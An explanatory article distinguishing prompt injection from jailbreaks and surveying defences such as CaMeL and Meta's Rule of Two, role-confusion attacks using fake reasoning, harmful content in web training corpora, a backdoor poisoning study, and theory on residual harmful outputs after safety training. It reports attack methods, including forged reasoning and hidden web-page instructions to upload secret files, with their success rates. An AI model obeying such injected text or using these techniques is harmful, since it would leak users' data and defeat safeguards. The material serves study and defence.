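OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first on its 2025 list for language-model applications. According to the security company Pillar Security, that entry treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The grouping makes sense because both attacks use crafted input to change a model's behaviour, and it gives developers one heading under which to test for such input. The drawback, Pillar Security points out, is that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying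 whether it covers jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some mixture.

Sander Schulhoff, who writes for the training site Learn Prompting, used to hold a similar view. He explained in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) that he had taken prompt injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking to mean tricking it into breaking a company's terms of service. Under those definitions, every jailbreak was a prompt injection. He changed his mind after an online exchange about an attack that used invisible text. Pliny the Prompter, a well-known writer of jailbreaks, questioned whether the attack was prompt injection, and Willison explained the distinction. Schulhoff concluded that the terms describe separate problems, and that prompt injection happens because current models can't tell the developer's original instructions from other text.

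The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection is most useful for deciding who should fix what. A company that trains a model can decide that it should never write scams and try to enforce this everywhere. But the company can't know who is allowed to see a particular firm's sales figures, so whoever builds the assistant has to supply that information and make the software act on it.

### Why the defences differ

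A scam message is harmful whoever asks for it, so safety training and classifiers can, at least in principle, work from the text of a jailbreak alone. Disguised requests are hard to catch mainly because the disguise hides what the user wants. With prompt injection, the text alone can't show whether to follow an instruction, because a request to forward the sales figures may be worded the same whether the user or a stranger wrote it.

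Willison warned in 2024 that a company could buy a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks and get little protection against prompt injection. The detector might block a sentimental story designed to extract a recipe for napalm but let through a plain instruction to send someone the sales figures.

Developers try to make models resist injection by training them to give priority to trusted instructions, marking outside text as data, and running classifiers that look for attacks. In January 2025, the system prompt for Operator, OpenAI's early web-browsing agent, told the model to ignore on-screen instructions. In Anthropic's computer-use tests from May 2025, Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of injection attacks without additional safeguards and 89% with them. Newer models may do better, but Willison argues that even 99% is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will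 look for the remaining 1%. Attackers who adapt to a defence tend to get past it. David C still recommends measures that lower the odds, but warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

Limits enforced by ordinary software outside the model are more dependable. David C advises that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If a random correspondent may not search Anna's files, a model reading the correspondent's email may not search them either. He also advises logging the model's tool use, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal the attempt.

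Meta proposed a similar rule in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. It allows an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Anna's assistant has all three properties. Under the rule, it could read strangers' emails and search her files as long as it needed her approval to send anything. Willison liked the rule but pointed out that an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things can do damage even without access to private data. Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that the second property also covers access to any important system. Meta changed its label for agents with only two of the properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

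Limits like these reduce what an agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes work by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues on designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An assistant that can do anything its owner asks, using anything it reads, is very hard to protect against prompt injection.

### How CaMeL works

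CaMeL is meant to keep more of the usefulness while enforcing the limits in software. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, and Willison explained it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

The design builds on one that Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. Untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Software passes results between the two models under labels, so the privileged model can issue a command to display "email summary 1" without reading the summary.

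Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in dividing the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. Suppose Anna asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the notes of their last meeting contain both his address and the document's name. The quarantined model has to read the notes to extract these details. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the privileged model will send the document there. The attacker has changed a piece of data that the plan relies on, without changing the plan itself.

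CaMeL fixes this by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. Willison illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language, with steps to fetch the last email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder.
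2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, begins to run the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source, which is untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address from the email. The interpreter requires the result to be in the form of an email address, and tags it as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks a policy. If the address is one that Anna's settings already trust, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask her to approve it.

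An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to search for sales figures, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. The instruction can still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but the policy check should catch that. Neither protection depends on a model detecting the attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents can do office-style tasks while resisting injections. They also claimed that CaMeL offers strong guarantees against unintended actions and data leaks. Willison said he had not seen such a claim made for any earlier defence, though he acknowledged that he liked CaMeL partly because it built on his own work. The guarantee matters more than the benchmark result, because the benchmark tests a fixed set of attacks and a determined attacker can try others.

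The guarantee depends on the quality of the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues said they had not fully solved prompt injection, because someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start to approve everything. The design also doesn't ensure that the quarantined model's answers are true, so a hostile email might still corrupt a summary, and Anna might act on it.

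*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and network connections. If a sandbox lets an assistant send email, an injection can still leak data in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL checks each message and where its contents came from. The paper also criticises the use of Python, even in restricted form, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove before a program runs where information will flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

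CaMeL would do nothing to stop Anna's own jailbreak, because the instruction comes from the rightful user. If she disguises her request for a scam message and the model writes it, the interpreter might prompt her to approve the pensioner's address, and she would approve it. Preventing such a jailbreak still depends on the model's refusals and on classifiers.

### Role confusion, a possible shared cause

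Although the defences differ, the two attacks may share part of their cause. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent the source of each piece of text in their input. They conclude that the text's style affects this representation more than the special tokens meant to mark the source.

Their main attack exploits reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning has its own role in the sequence, and a model normally acts on its conclusions. For each harmful request, Ye and colleagues had another model write fake reasoning that imitated the target model's style and concluded that the request was allowed. They put the request and the fake reasoning in a single ordinary user message and did not refine it.

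They tested six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models answered at most 4% of the plain requests. With the fake reasoning added, o4-mini and two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, answered more than 80%, and three versions of GPT-5 answered between 17% and 52%. OpenAI's own documentation reports success rates of 4% or less for ordinary jailbreaks on these models, but those figures are only loosely comparable.

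The plausibility of the fake reasoning hardly mattered. Reasoning that gave absurd grounds for complying, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible grounds.

The attacks depended heavily on style. When Ye and colleagues had a model rewrite each fake passage in more normal language, keeping the argument the same, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. In a finer breakdown, replacing just the phrase "The user", which is typical of the models' reasoning, cut success to 42%, and turning the clipped sentences into standard prose cut it to 26%.

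The same trick worked as a prompt injection. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to find a file of secrets and upload it to an outside server. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to upload the file, even if the upload failed. Across 100 pages, the plain instruction succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding fake reasoning to the page raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

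To study the models' internal processing, Ye and colleagues built probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). To train them, they put identical copies of ordinary web text inside the markers for each role: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output. Since the copies differed only in their markers, the probes could learn only how the markers changed the activations.

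They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning across its tokens. It scored 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with everything marked as the user's text. Text that merely sounded like reasoning produced much the same internal pattern as text marked as reasoning. In a larger test on four open models, text written by real users still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when it was marked as tool output. An injected command in a web page depends on much the same mistake, in which the model identifies the source of text by how it sounds rather than how it is marked.

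The readings also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 jailbreak attempts, half of them in the rewritten style, by how strongly the fake passage registered as the model's own reasoning. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. For injections, they placed the same command in 212 templates, some of which just labeled it as written by the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least strongly as user text to 70% where it registered most strongly.

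This is good evidence that confusion about roles contributes to both attacks, but not that it fully explains them. Rewriting a passage may have other effects, such as making a bad argument easier for a safety-trained model to recognise. The probes covered only open models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, so nobody has shown the same internal pattern in GPT-5 or the stronger models released since. Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to teach models to recognise this particular attack, but they think the underlying weakness will remain.

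Later work supports one part of their account, that models place great trust in their own reasoning. In August 2026, Willison described how researchers exploited the encrypted reasoning that AI companies return to customers. They got a model to reason about uploading a file to an outside server, then gave the encrypted passage to another model. Models were much more likely to follow instructions that arrived this way. The attack didn't need to imitate a model's reasoning, because the passage was real reasoning. The researchers could no longer carry out these attacks after reporting them to the companies.

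Role confusion also doesn't explain every jailbreak. Ye and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that impersonate a more trusted source, and note that chat jailbreaks are a broader group. A user who encodes a harmful request, or works up to it through a series of innocent questions, needn't impersonate anyone. Better recognition of roles would help against fake reasoning and hidden commands, but not against Anna's request for a scam, which really does come from the user.

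### What harmful knowledge has to do with it

A jailbreak for drug-making instructions, such as one that uses fake reasoning, is useful to the attacker only if the model can produce those instructions. The model may have learned the chemistry from web text during pretraining, or it may be able to work it out from harmless sources.

The plain injection requires no harmful knowledge. To send the sales figures to a stranger, the assistant has to understand a request, search a mailbox and fill in an address, which are all skills Anna wants it to have. If a developer removed every scam, exploit and weapon recipe from the pretraining data, the assistant might be unable to write a convincing scam, but it could still send the sales figures. Harmful web text is therefore relevant to jailbreaks, but it is relevant to prompt injections only when the injected text asks for something that requires harmful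 knowledge.

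## What the web text used for training contains

Much of the text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a free web archive that adds a new snapshot about once a month. Developers turn snapshots into a web corpus by removing duplicates, pages in unwanted languages, and pages that their filters mark as poor or harmful. Researchers who have audited this text mostly estimate that 2% to 6% of its pages are harmful. But they define harm differently, and have mostly looked for abuse and pornography rather than the knowledge that a jailbreak might extract.

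### What auditors count as harmful

In an early audit, *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) checked 5.8 million pages from the late-2020 snapshot for hate speech and sexual content only. A list of hateful phrases flagged 6.4% of pages, a neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.2%, and a simpler statistical classifier flagged 4.0%.

The three methods flagged different pages, although their totals look similar. The phrase list caught racial slurs, the simpler classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages flagged by the neural network were violent pornography. The totals also depend on the threshold used. Luccioni and Viviano counted a page as hateful if it contained at least three phrases from the list. Requiring only one phrase would have raised the share to 17.8%, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.2%.

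In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) considered a page's intent as well as its subject. They called a page toxic if it promoted harm or explained how to cause it, and topical if it discussed a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report or a medical leaflet on self-harm might. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Other researchers had made C4 and FineWeb by filtering Common Crawl.

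| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: misinformation and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Mendu and colleagues found toxic hate and violence on 0.2% of Common Crawl pages, while Luccioni and Viviano's detectors had flagged 4 to 6% for hate speech. Different definitions probably account for most of the gap, though the web may also have changed between the two samples. A detector trained on tweets reacts to hostile words, whereas Mendu and colleagues asked whether the page promoted hatred. GPT-4o also missed some of this content, finding 61% of the pages with toxic hate or violence in a test set of 491 pages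 that two experts had labelled by hand. Across all categories, it found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. Up to a third of the test pages were toxic, far more than on the web, so its error rates on ordinary pages may differ.

Filtering explains some of the differences between the three sources. C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, which helps explain why its share of sexual content is so low. Toxic self-harm pages, mostly about extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, make up a larger share of FineWeb than of raw Common Crawl. One likely reason is that quality filters remove a lot of shopping pages, which increases the share of the other kinds of pages that remain.

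*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an August 2026 audit of the text used to train Olmo 3, the open model discussed earlier. A classifier scored about 1.15 trillion tokens of this text for safety and rated 4.7% of distinct documents harmful. Most of those ratings were wrong. Of 975 documents rated severe, a second check confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. The false alarms included website registration records, chemical safety sheets and source code. Of the documents with the lowest harmful score, 85% fell below the threshold for harm on the second check. If that rate held for every flagged document, the harmful share would fall from 4.7% to about 0.7%. But nobody checked how many harmful documents the classifier had missed, so the true share could be higher.

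A subject's share of distinct documents can also differ from its share of the training text. The developers of Olmo 3 repeated documents that scored well for quality two to seven times in the training mix. An audit could therefore count a well-written page on a dangerous subject once, even if the page appeared several times in training.

Results for English may not carry over to other languages. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, examined 11 open Chinese corpora and six Chinese snapshots of Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026. They found widely varying amounts of polluted text in many of the corpora, and the pollution in the snapshots changed over time.

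Outsiders can audit only the corpora that developers publish. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they filter harmful text. The reports for GPT-4, an early version of Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention a filtering method.

### Abuse, dangerous knowledge, jailbreaks and stories about AI

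Most audits measure abusive text, such as hate speech, harassment and violent pornography. Such text can teach a model to write threats and insults, but not to find software flaws or explain how to grow a virus.

The dual-use knowledge an attacker needs often appears in respectable sources. A virology paper contains no abusive language, and Mendu and colleagues class tutorials on ethical hacking as topical, the kind of page they want developers to keep. A corpus could therefore do well in a toxicity audit and still contain most of what an attacker needs. The "illegal activities" row partly overlaps with this concern, since it includes detailed guides to financial fraud.

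The best figures for dual-use knowledge concern biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched a filtered web corpus for terms associated with biological threats and flagged the 8.42% of documents that contained at least two of them. The dangerous share is far smaller, because the list includes "pathogen", which appears in plenty of harmless text. They deliberately removed too much rather than too little. In a smaller set of selected text for a later stage of training, the word list flagged 9.36% of documents, and a classifier then cleared almost half of those, leaving 4.96% of the set flagged.

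Nobody seems to have measured what share of a training corpus consists of jailbreak prompts and transcripts. The closest figure is for prompt injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of such attacks. It confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Another 10,700 or so pages contained the phrases but no confirmed attack. These were often tutorials, news stories or code examples, which a model could also learn about attacks from. The search would have missed most role-play and encoded requests.

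Jailbreak prompts are easy to find online. *SoK* (2025) describes a public dataset of 445,752 of them from 48 sources. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, they would make up only 0.003% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Transcripts in which a chatbot gives in might teach a model that chatbots give in to such prompts, or they might help it recognise an attack. But jailbreaks can work without such examples in the training data, because the first "Do Anything Now" prompts worked on a model that had finished pretraining before anyone wrote them.

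Stories about AI systems that misbehave could affect a model's behavior more than its knowledge. If most AI systems in its training text deceive people, a model may be more likely to do so when a developer tells it that it is an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to find text about AI and flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. The list covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile robots and other sinister non-human minds, so the share about misbehaving AI is smaller, but they gave no separate figure for it.

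### How filters work and where they fail

The filter that needs the least computation is a blocklist of web addresses, because the software doesn't have to read the page. Several corpus projects use UT1, a set of lists that schools use to control internet access. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reported about 3.7 million entries in UT1's adult list. People and programs add entries, and the maintainer updates the lists two or three times a week. The filter misses new sites until they are listed, and blocking a whole social network can remove harmless pages along with the pornographic ones. *GlotCC* (2024) explains that its developers used UT1 only to label pages and left deletion to the user, mainly because the list contains false positives.

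A word list catches harmful pages on unlisted sites, but it also removes pages that use the listed words harmlessly. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the obscenity list. The list had removed about 8% of the documents and 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long document is more likely to contain at least one listed word. When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

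The word list removed a disproportionate share of text associated with minorities. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect, and found that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The list was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were innocent, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to filter web corpora at all.

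Classifiers trained on labelled examples can take context into account, but what they catch depends on the examples. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl. Two of the classifiers, which developers had used on well-known corpora, flagged 2,649 and 2,155 sentences as harmful. The second flagged only 36% of the sentences that the first did. In most comparisons, the filters also removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The obscenity list from C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, partly because it removed so many mentions of pornographic actresses.

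Quality filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source, are a poor substitute for filters that target harmful content. They can keep a racist essay or bomb manual if it is clearly written. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter on Wikipedia, and it removed 15% of sentences overall but kept about 90% of those that the other filters had marked as harmful.

Developers can combine filtering methods to reduce the computation needed. O'Brien and colleagues first used their word list, which cleared more than 90% of documents. A small neural network, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then classified the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. It still misses any dangerous document that avoids the listed terms, because the word list clears the document before it reaches the classifier.

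### The arithmetic of scale

Every filter lets some harmful text through and removes some harmless text. In a very large corpus, even low error rates add up to a lot of text. Suppose 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is harmful. That is 15 billion tokens, and a filter that catches 95% of them leaves 750 million, as much text as 7,500 books of 100,000 tokens each.

If the same filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless text, it also removes about 150 billion harmless tokens, so more than 90% of the text it removes is harmless. This happens whenever the targeted text is rare, and it helps explain why so few of the documents rated severe in the Olmo 3 data were actually severe. A stricter filter would leave less dangerous text but remove more medical text, security research and minority writing.

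The 750 million tokens may matter little if they are scattered fragments, but a lot if they include complete, repeated instructions. It would help to know how little text can teach a model a behaviour.

### A few hundred planted documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by planting documents in pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents to each training set. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

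Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. To test this, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

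The attack worked on models of every size tested when 250 documents were planted, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

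The same pattern appeared when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. It appeared again in a test much closer to a jailbreak, in which they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. But in this test the planted examples were in the fine-tuning data, which the developer controls more closely than the web.

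An attack through the web looks feasible if it needs only 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to affect 0.27% of an open corpus, more than a thousand times the share that worked on their largest model. Filters remove most junk, however. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) follows pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. Two Common Crawl snapshots contained 36 of these pages, and one of them reached FineWeb, where the language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would need about 9,000 crawled pages to get 250 into the corpus. This estimate is very weak because it rests on a single page, and readable text would probably pass the filters more often than nonsense.

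Producing gibberish is much simpler than giving competent help with a crime. Souly and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and they did not test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German trigger. The trigger probably makes the task easier, because ordinary text never contains it, so the model never learns to do anything else after it. Their result shows that a tiny share of a corpus can have a large effect when the documents all teach the same thing, but not that any 250 harmful pages would teach a model to make a weapon.

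### What an audit cannot show

An audit measures what the text contains, but a model may learn more or less than that. A model trained on a dangerous procedure that appears only once may retain nothing useful. A model may also produce harmful text from several innocent examples, as Luccioni and Viviano noted in 2021. To find out what a particular kind of text contributes, researchers have to train models with and without it.

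Mendu and colleagues had six base models continue the openings of web passages, then used GPT-4o to check the results for toxicity. It labelled 76% of the results toxic when the opening was toxic, compared with about 10% when the opening was safe. But GPT-4o read the opening and the continuation together, so it could have applied the label because of the opening alone. All six models had also learned from web text, so the test could not show how they would have behaved without harmful pages in their training data.

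The same text can also produce models with different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports on 150 small models, each with a billion parameters. The researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 data mixtures, using different random seeds, and then ran the same safety training on two separate copies of each model. They recorded how often each of the final models failed to refuse each prompt in a shared set of jailbreaks.

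Two models from the same pretraining run were weak against almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, for models trained on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another run in only 27% of pairs. Even knowing everything in the corpus would therefore not help much to predict which jailbreaks work on a given model, at least for models of this size. The corpus could still affect how often models give in overall, because these correlations compare which prompts succeed, not how many.

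## What theory says about suppressing learned behaviour

In the standard mathematical account, safety training makes a harmful answer that the model could already give much less likely, but never impossible. Several researchers have proved, under various assumptions, that there will always be some input that brings such answers back, or some attacks that get past a filter. These theorems help explain why jailbreaks keep appearing, but most show only that a successful input exists, not that anyone could find it. The most relevant ones also assume that harmful answers survive the training.

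### Why reward training leaves a remainder

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model trained only to maximise its score would end up repeating the few answers that score best. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, so that training maximises

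average reward − β × KL(new model, earlier model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers that the new model gives. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible result is

p_new(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, p_ref is the earlier model, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which rewrites the quantity to maximise as β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the new model and this formula. Training can't change the first term, and the divergence is smallest when the new model matches the formula exactly. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) explains that direct preference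 optimisation, one of the steps that taught Olmo 3 to refuse, has the same optimum.

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so any answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. Suppose the earlier model writes a scam message with probability 0.30 when asked for one, and otherwise refuses. The reward for refusing is 8 points higher than for writing the scam, and β is 1. The odds of a scam start at 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Training divides them by e⁸, about 2,981, which leaves a probability of about 0.00014, or one in 7,000. If someone asks 10,000 times and the answers are independent, the probability of getting at least one scam is 1 − (1 − 0.000144)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.76.

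A probability above zero can still be negligible. If β were 0.5 instead of 1, the same reward gap would divide the odds by e¹⁶. An attacker making 10,000 attempts would then have a probability of only about 0.0005 of succeeding at least once, and would need about 14 million attempts for an even chance.

Other methods also leave a small probability of the unwanted behaviour. In best-of-N sampling, software takes N answers from the earlier model and keeps the one that scores highest. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the most reward that any method can gain for a given divergence, and reports that best-of-N comes close to this limit. With N = 8, the software returns a scam only if all eight answers are scams, and the probability of that is 0.30⁸, or about 0.00007.

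To remove the remainder, the training target would have to give banned answers a probability of exactly zero. Korbak and colleagues describe such a target for a chatbot that must never swear. It sets the probability of every answer containing a swear word to zero and rescales the earlier probabilities of the rest. A program can recognise swear words, but nobody has one that recognises every message that would help a fraudster. A language model also can't match the target exactly, because its final calculation gives every token a probability above zero. However, the software that picks tokens often discards the least likely ones.

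The formula describes where ideal training ends, and real training may not get there. In the example, removing the scam completely would lower the quantity that training maximises by only about 0.00014 points, so training barely favours leaving a small probability over leaving none. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. How much of a harmful answer's probability survives in a real model therefore depends on the details of its training and has to be measured.

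### How an input can undo the suppression

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of a harmful answer after training equal its odds in the earlier model, multiplied by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the extra reward for refusing. An attacker can raise the earlier odds, narrow the gap, or do both:

| Prompt | Probability of the scam in the earlier model | Reward gap | Probability after training |
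|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.30 | 8 | 0.00014 |
| Prompt that makes the scam a natural continuation | 0.999 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Prompt that disguises the harm | 0.30 | 2 | 0.055 |
| Prompt that does both | 0.999 | 2 | 0.99 |

An input full of invented examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests could raise the base model's odds of complying, because a base model continues patterns. An encoded or fictional request might narrow the gap between the rater's scores for refusing and complying if the rater doesn't detect the harm. Korbak and colleagues note that the reward models used as raters are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them give wrong scores.

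The rater is absent once the chatbot is in use, so the chatbot's answers depend on how the rater scored similar prompts during training or, if training included none, on how the model extends what it learned to new ones. The formula gives the ideal answer for each prompt separately, but no developer can train on every prompt.

The formula also implies that a well-trained model should often recover from a bad start. Suppose an attacker gets the model to begin its answer with the opening words of the scam. If the earlier model would have refused at that point 1% of the time, and a late refusal earned the full 8 points, the ideal model would refuse about 97% of the time. Real models have often done worse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model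 trained this way can fail once anything gets it past those tokens.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why nearly all the adjustment in safety training comes from the first few tokens of an answer. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, a language model tends to continue it as one even without safety training, so there is little to correct in the later tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a way around this, in which the model assesses the request before deciding how to respond, and training changes the whole assessment. This shallow suppression therefore looks more like a fault in common training methods than a limit on what training can do.

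### Harmful text and imitation

In their analysis of pretraining, Su and colleagues divide each prompt into a concept, the information it asks for, and a query, the wording around it. In a request for a scam message, the concept is the scam, and the query might be a plain request or a story in which a character needs the message. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. Su and colleagues assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that the query affects only how likely each one is.

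They treat the prompts in the corpus as random draws from a fixed source, with a share α that have harmful concepts. They measure error by the total variation distance between the model's answers and the true distribution of answers. This distance is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have nothing in common. Their first theorem states that, with high probability,

average error on harmful prompts ≤ (error on training prompts + gap) ÷ α

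The gap allows for the difference between the training prompts and new prompts from the same source. The error is divided by α, the share of prompts that are harmful, because all of it could fall on those prompts. If the overall error is 0.02 and a tenth of prompts are harmful, the average error on harmful prompts can't exceed 0.2. A low error means the model closely imitates the harmful answers in the world its corpus describes. Su and colleagues conclude that a model that has learned its corpus well will reproduce the harmful behaviour in it.

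The theorem supports this conclusion only if α is fairly large. With 0.02 as the sum of the error and the gap, it gives these limits:

| Harmful share α | Upper limit on error |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 10 |

The distance can never exceed 1, so a model could get every harmful prompt completely wrong and still satisfy the last two limits. A share of 0.04 is close to the share of toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl, though α counts prompts, not pages. The lowest share, 0.002, comes from Meta's report on Llama 2, in which a classifier labelled about 0.2% of documents harmful. Su and colleagues argue that this is far too low because the classifier scored documents line by line and averaged the results. A bomb recipe made up mostly of innocent-looking chemistry could therefore pass as harmless. Their criticism is fair, but they offer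 no better figure.

The gap is a bigger problem. In the simplest version of Su and colleagues' estimate, it is roughly the square root of K/2n, where K is the number of parameters and n is the number of distinct prompts in the corpus. They put n above 10 billion. With a billion parameters and 10 billion prompts, the gap is about 0.22, which they consider informative because it is below 1. But the limit for harmful prompts divides the gap by α, the harmful share, and even an α of 0.10 raises 0.22 to 2.2, well above 1.

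The theorem can't prove that models learn harmful behaviour from a small share of their training text, but they may still do so. Souly and colleagues planted a simple behaviour with a far smaller share than any in the table. The theorem also doesn't show that a model trained without harmful text would be safe, because it limits only the error of a model that has seen such text.

### A proof that jailbreaks exist

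The second theorem from Su and colleagues concerns models after safety training. It assumes that almost all of such a model's possible answers to a harmful request are either relevant harmful answers or safe ones, and that training has not eliminated the harmful ones. As evidence that harmful answers remain, Su and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who got such answers from Llama 2 by varying how the software picks tokens. The theorem counts a prompt as a jailbreak if the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least a small threshold p. It also assumes that an attacker can reword the query to shift the model's output probabilities by a distance of up to ε.

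The proof treats every possible set of output probabilities as a point in a space. If a request has many possible harmful answers, a large part of this space lies in the region where their combined probability exceeds p. Many of the remaining points lie within ε of that region, so a reworded query can move the model into it. The probability that a trained model has a jailbreak for the request is then at least

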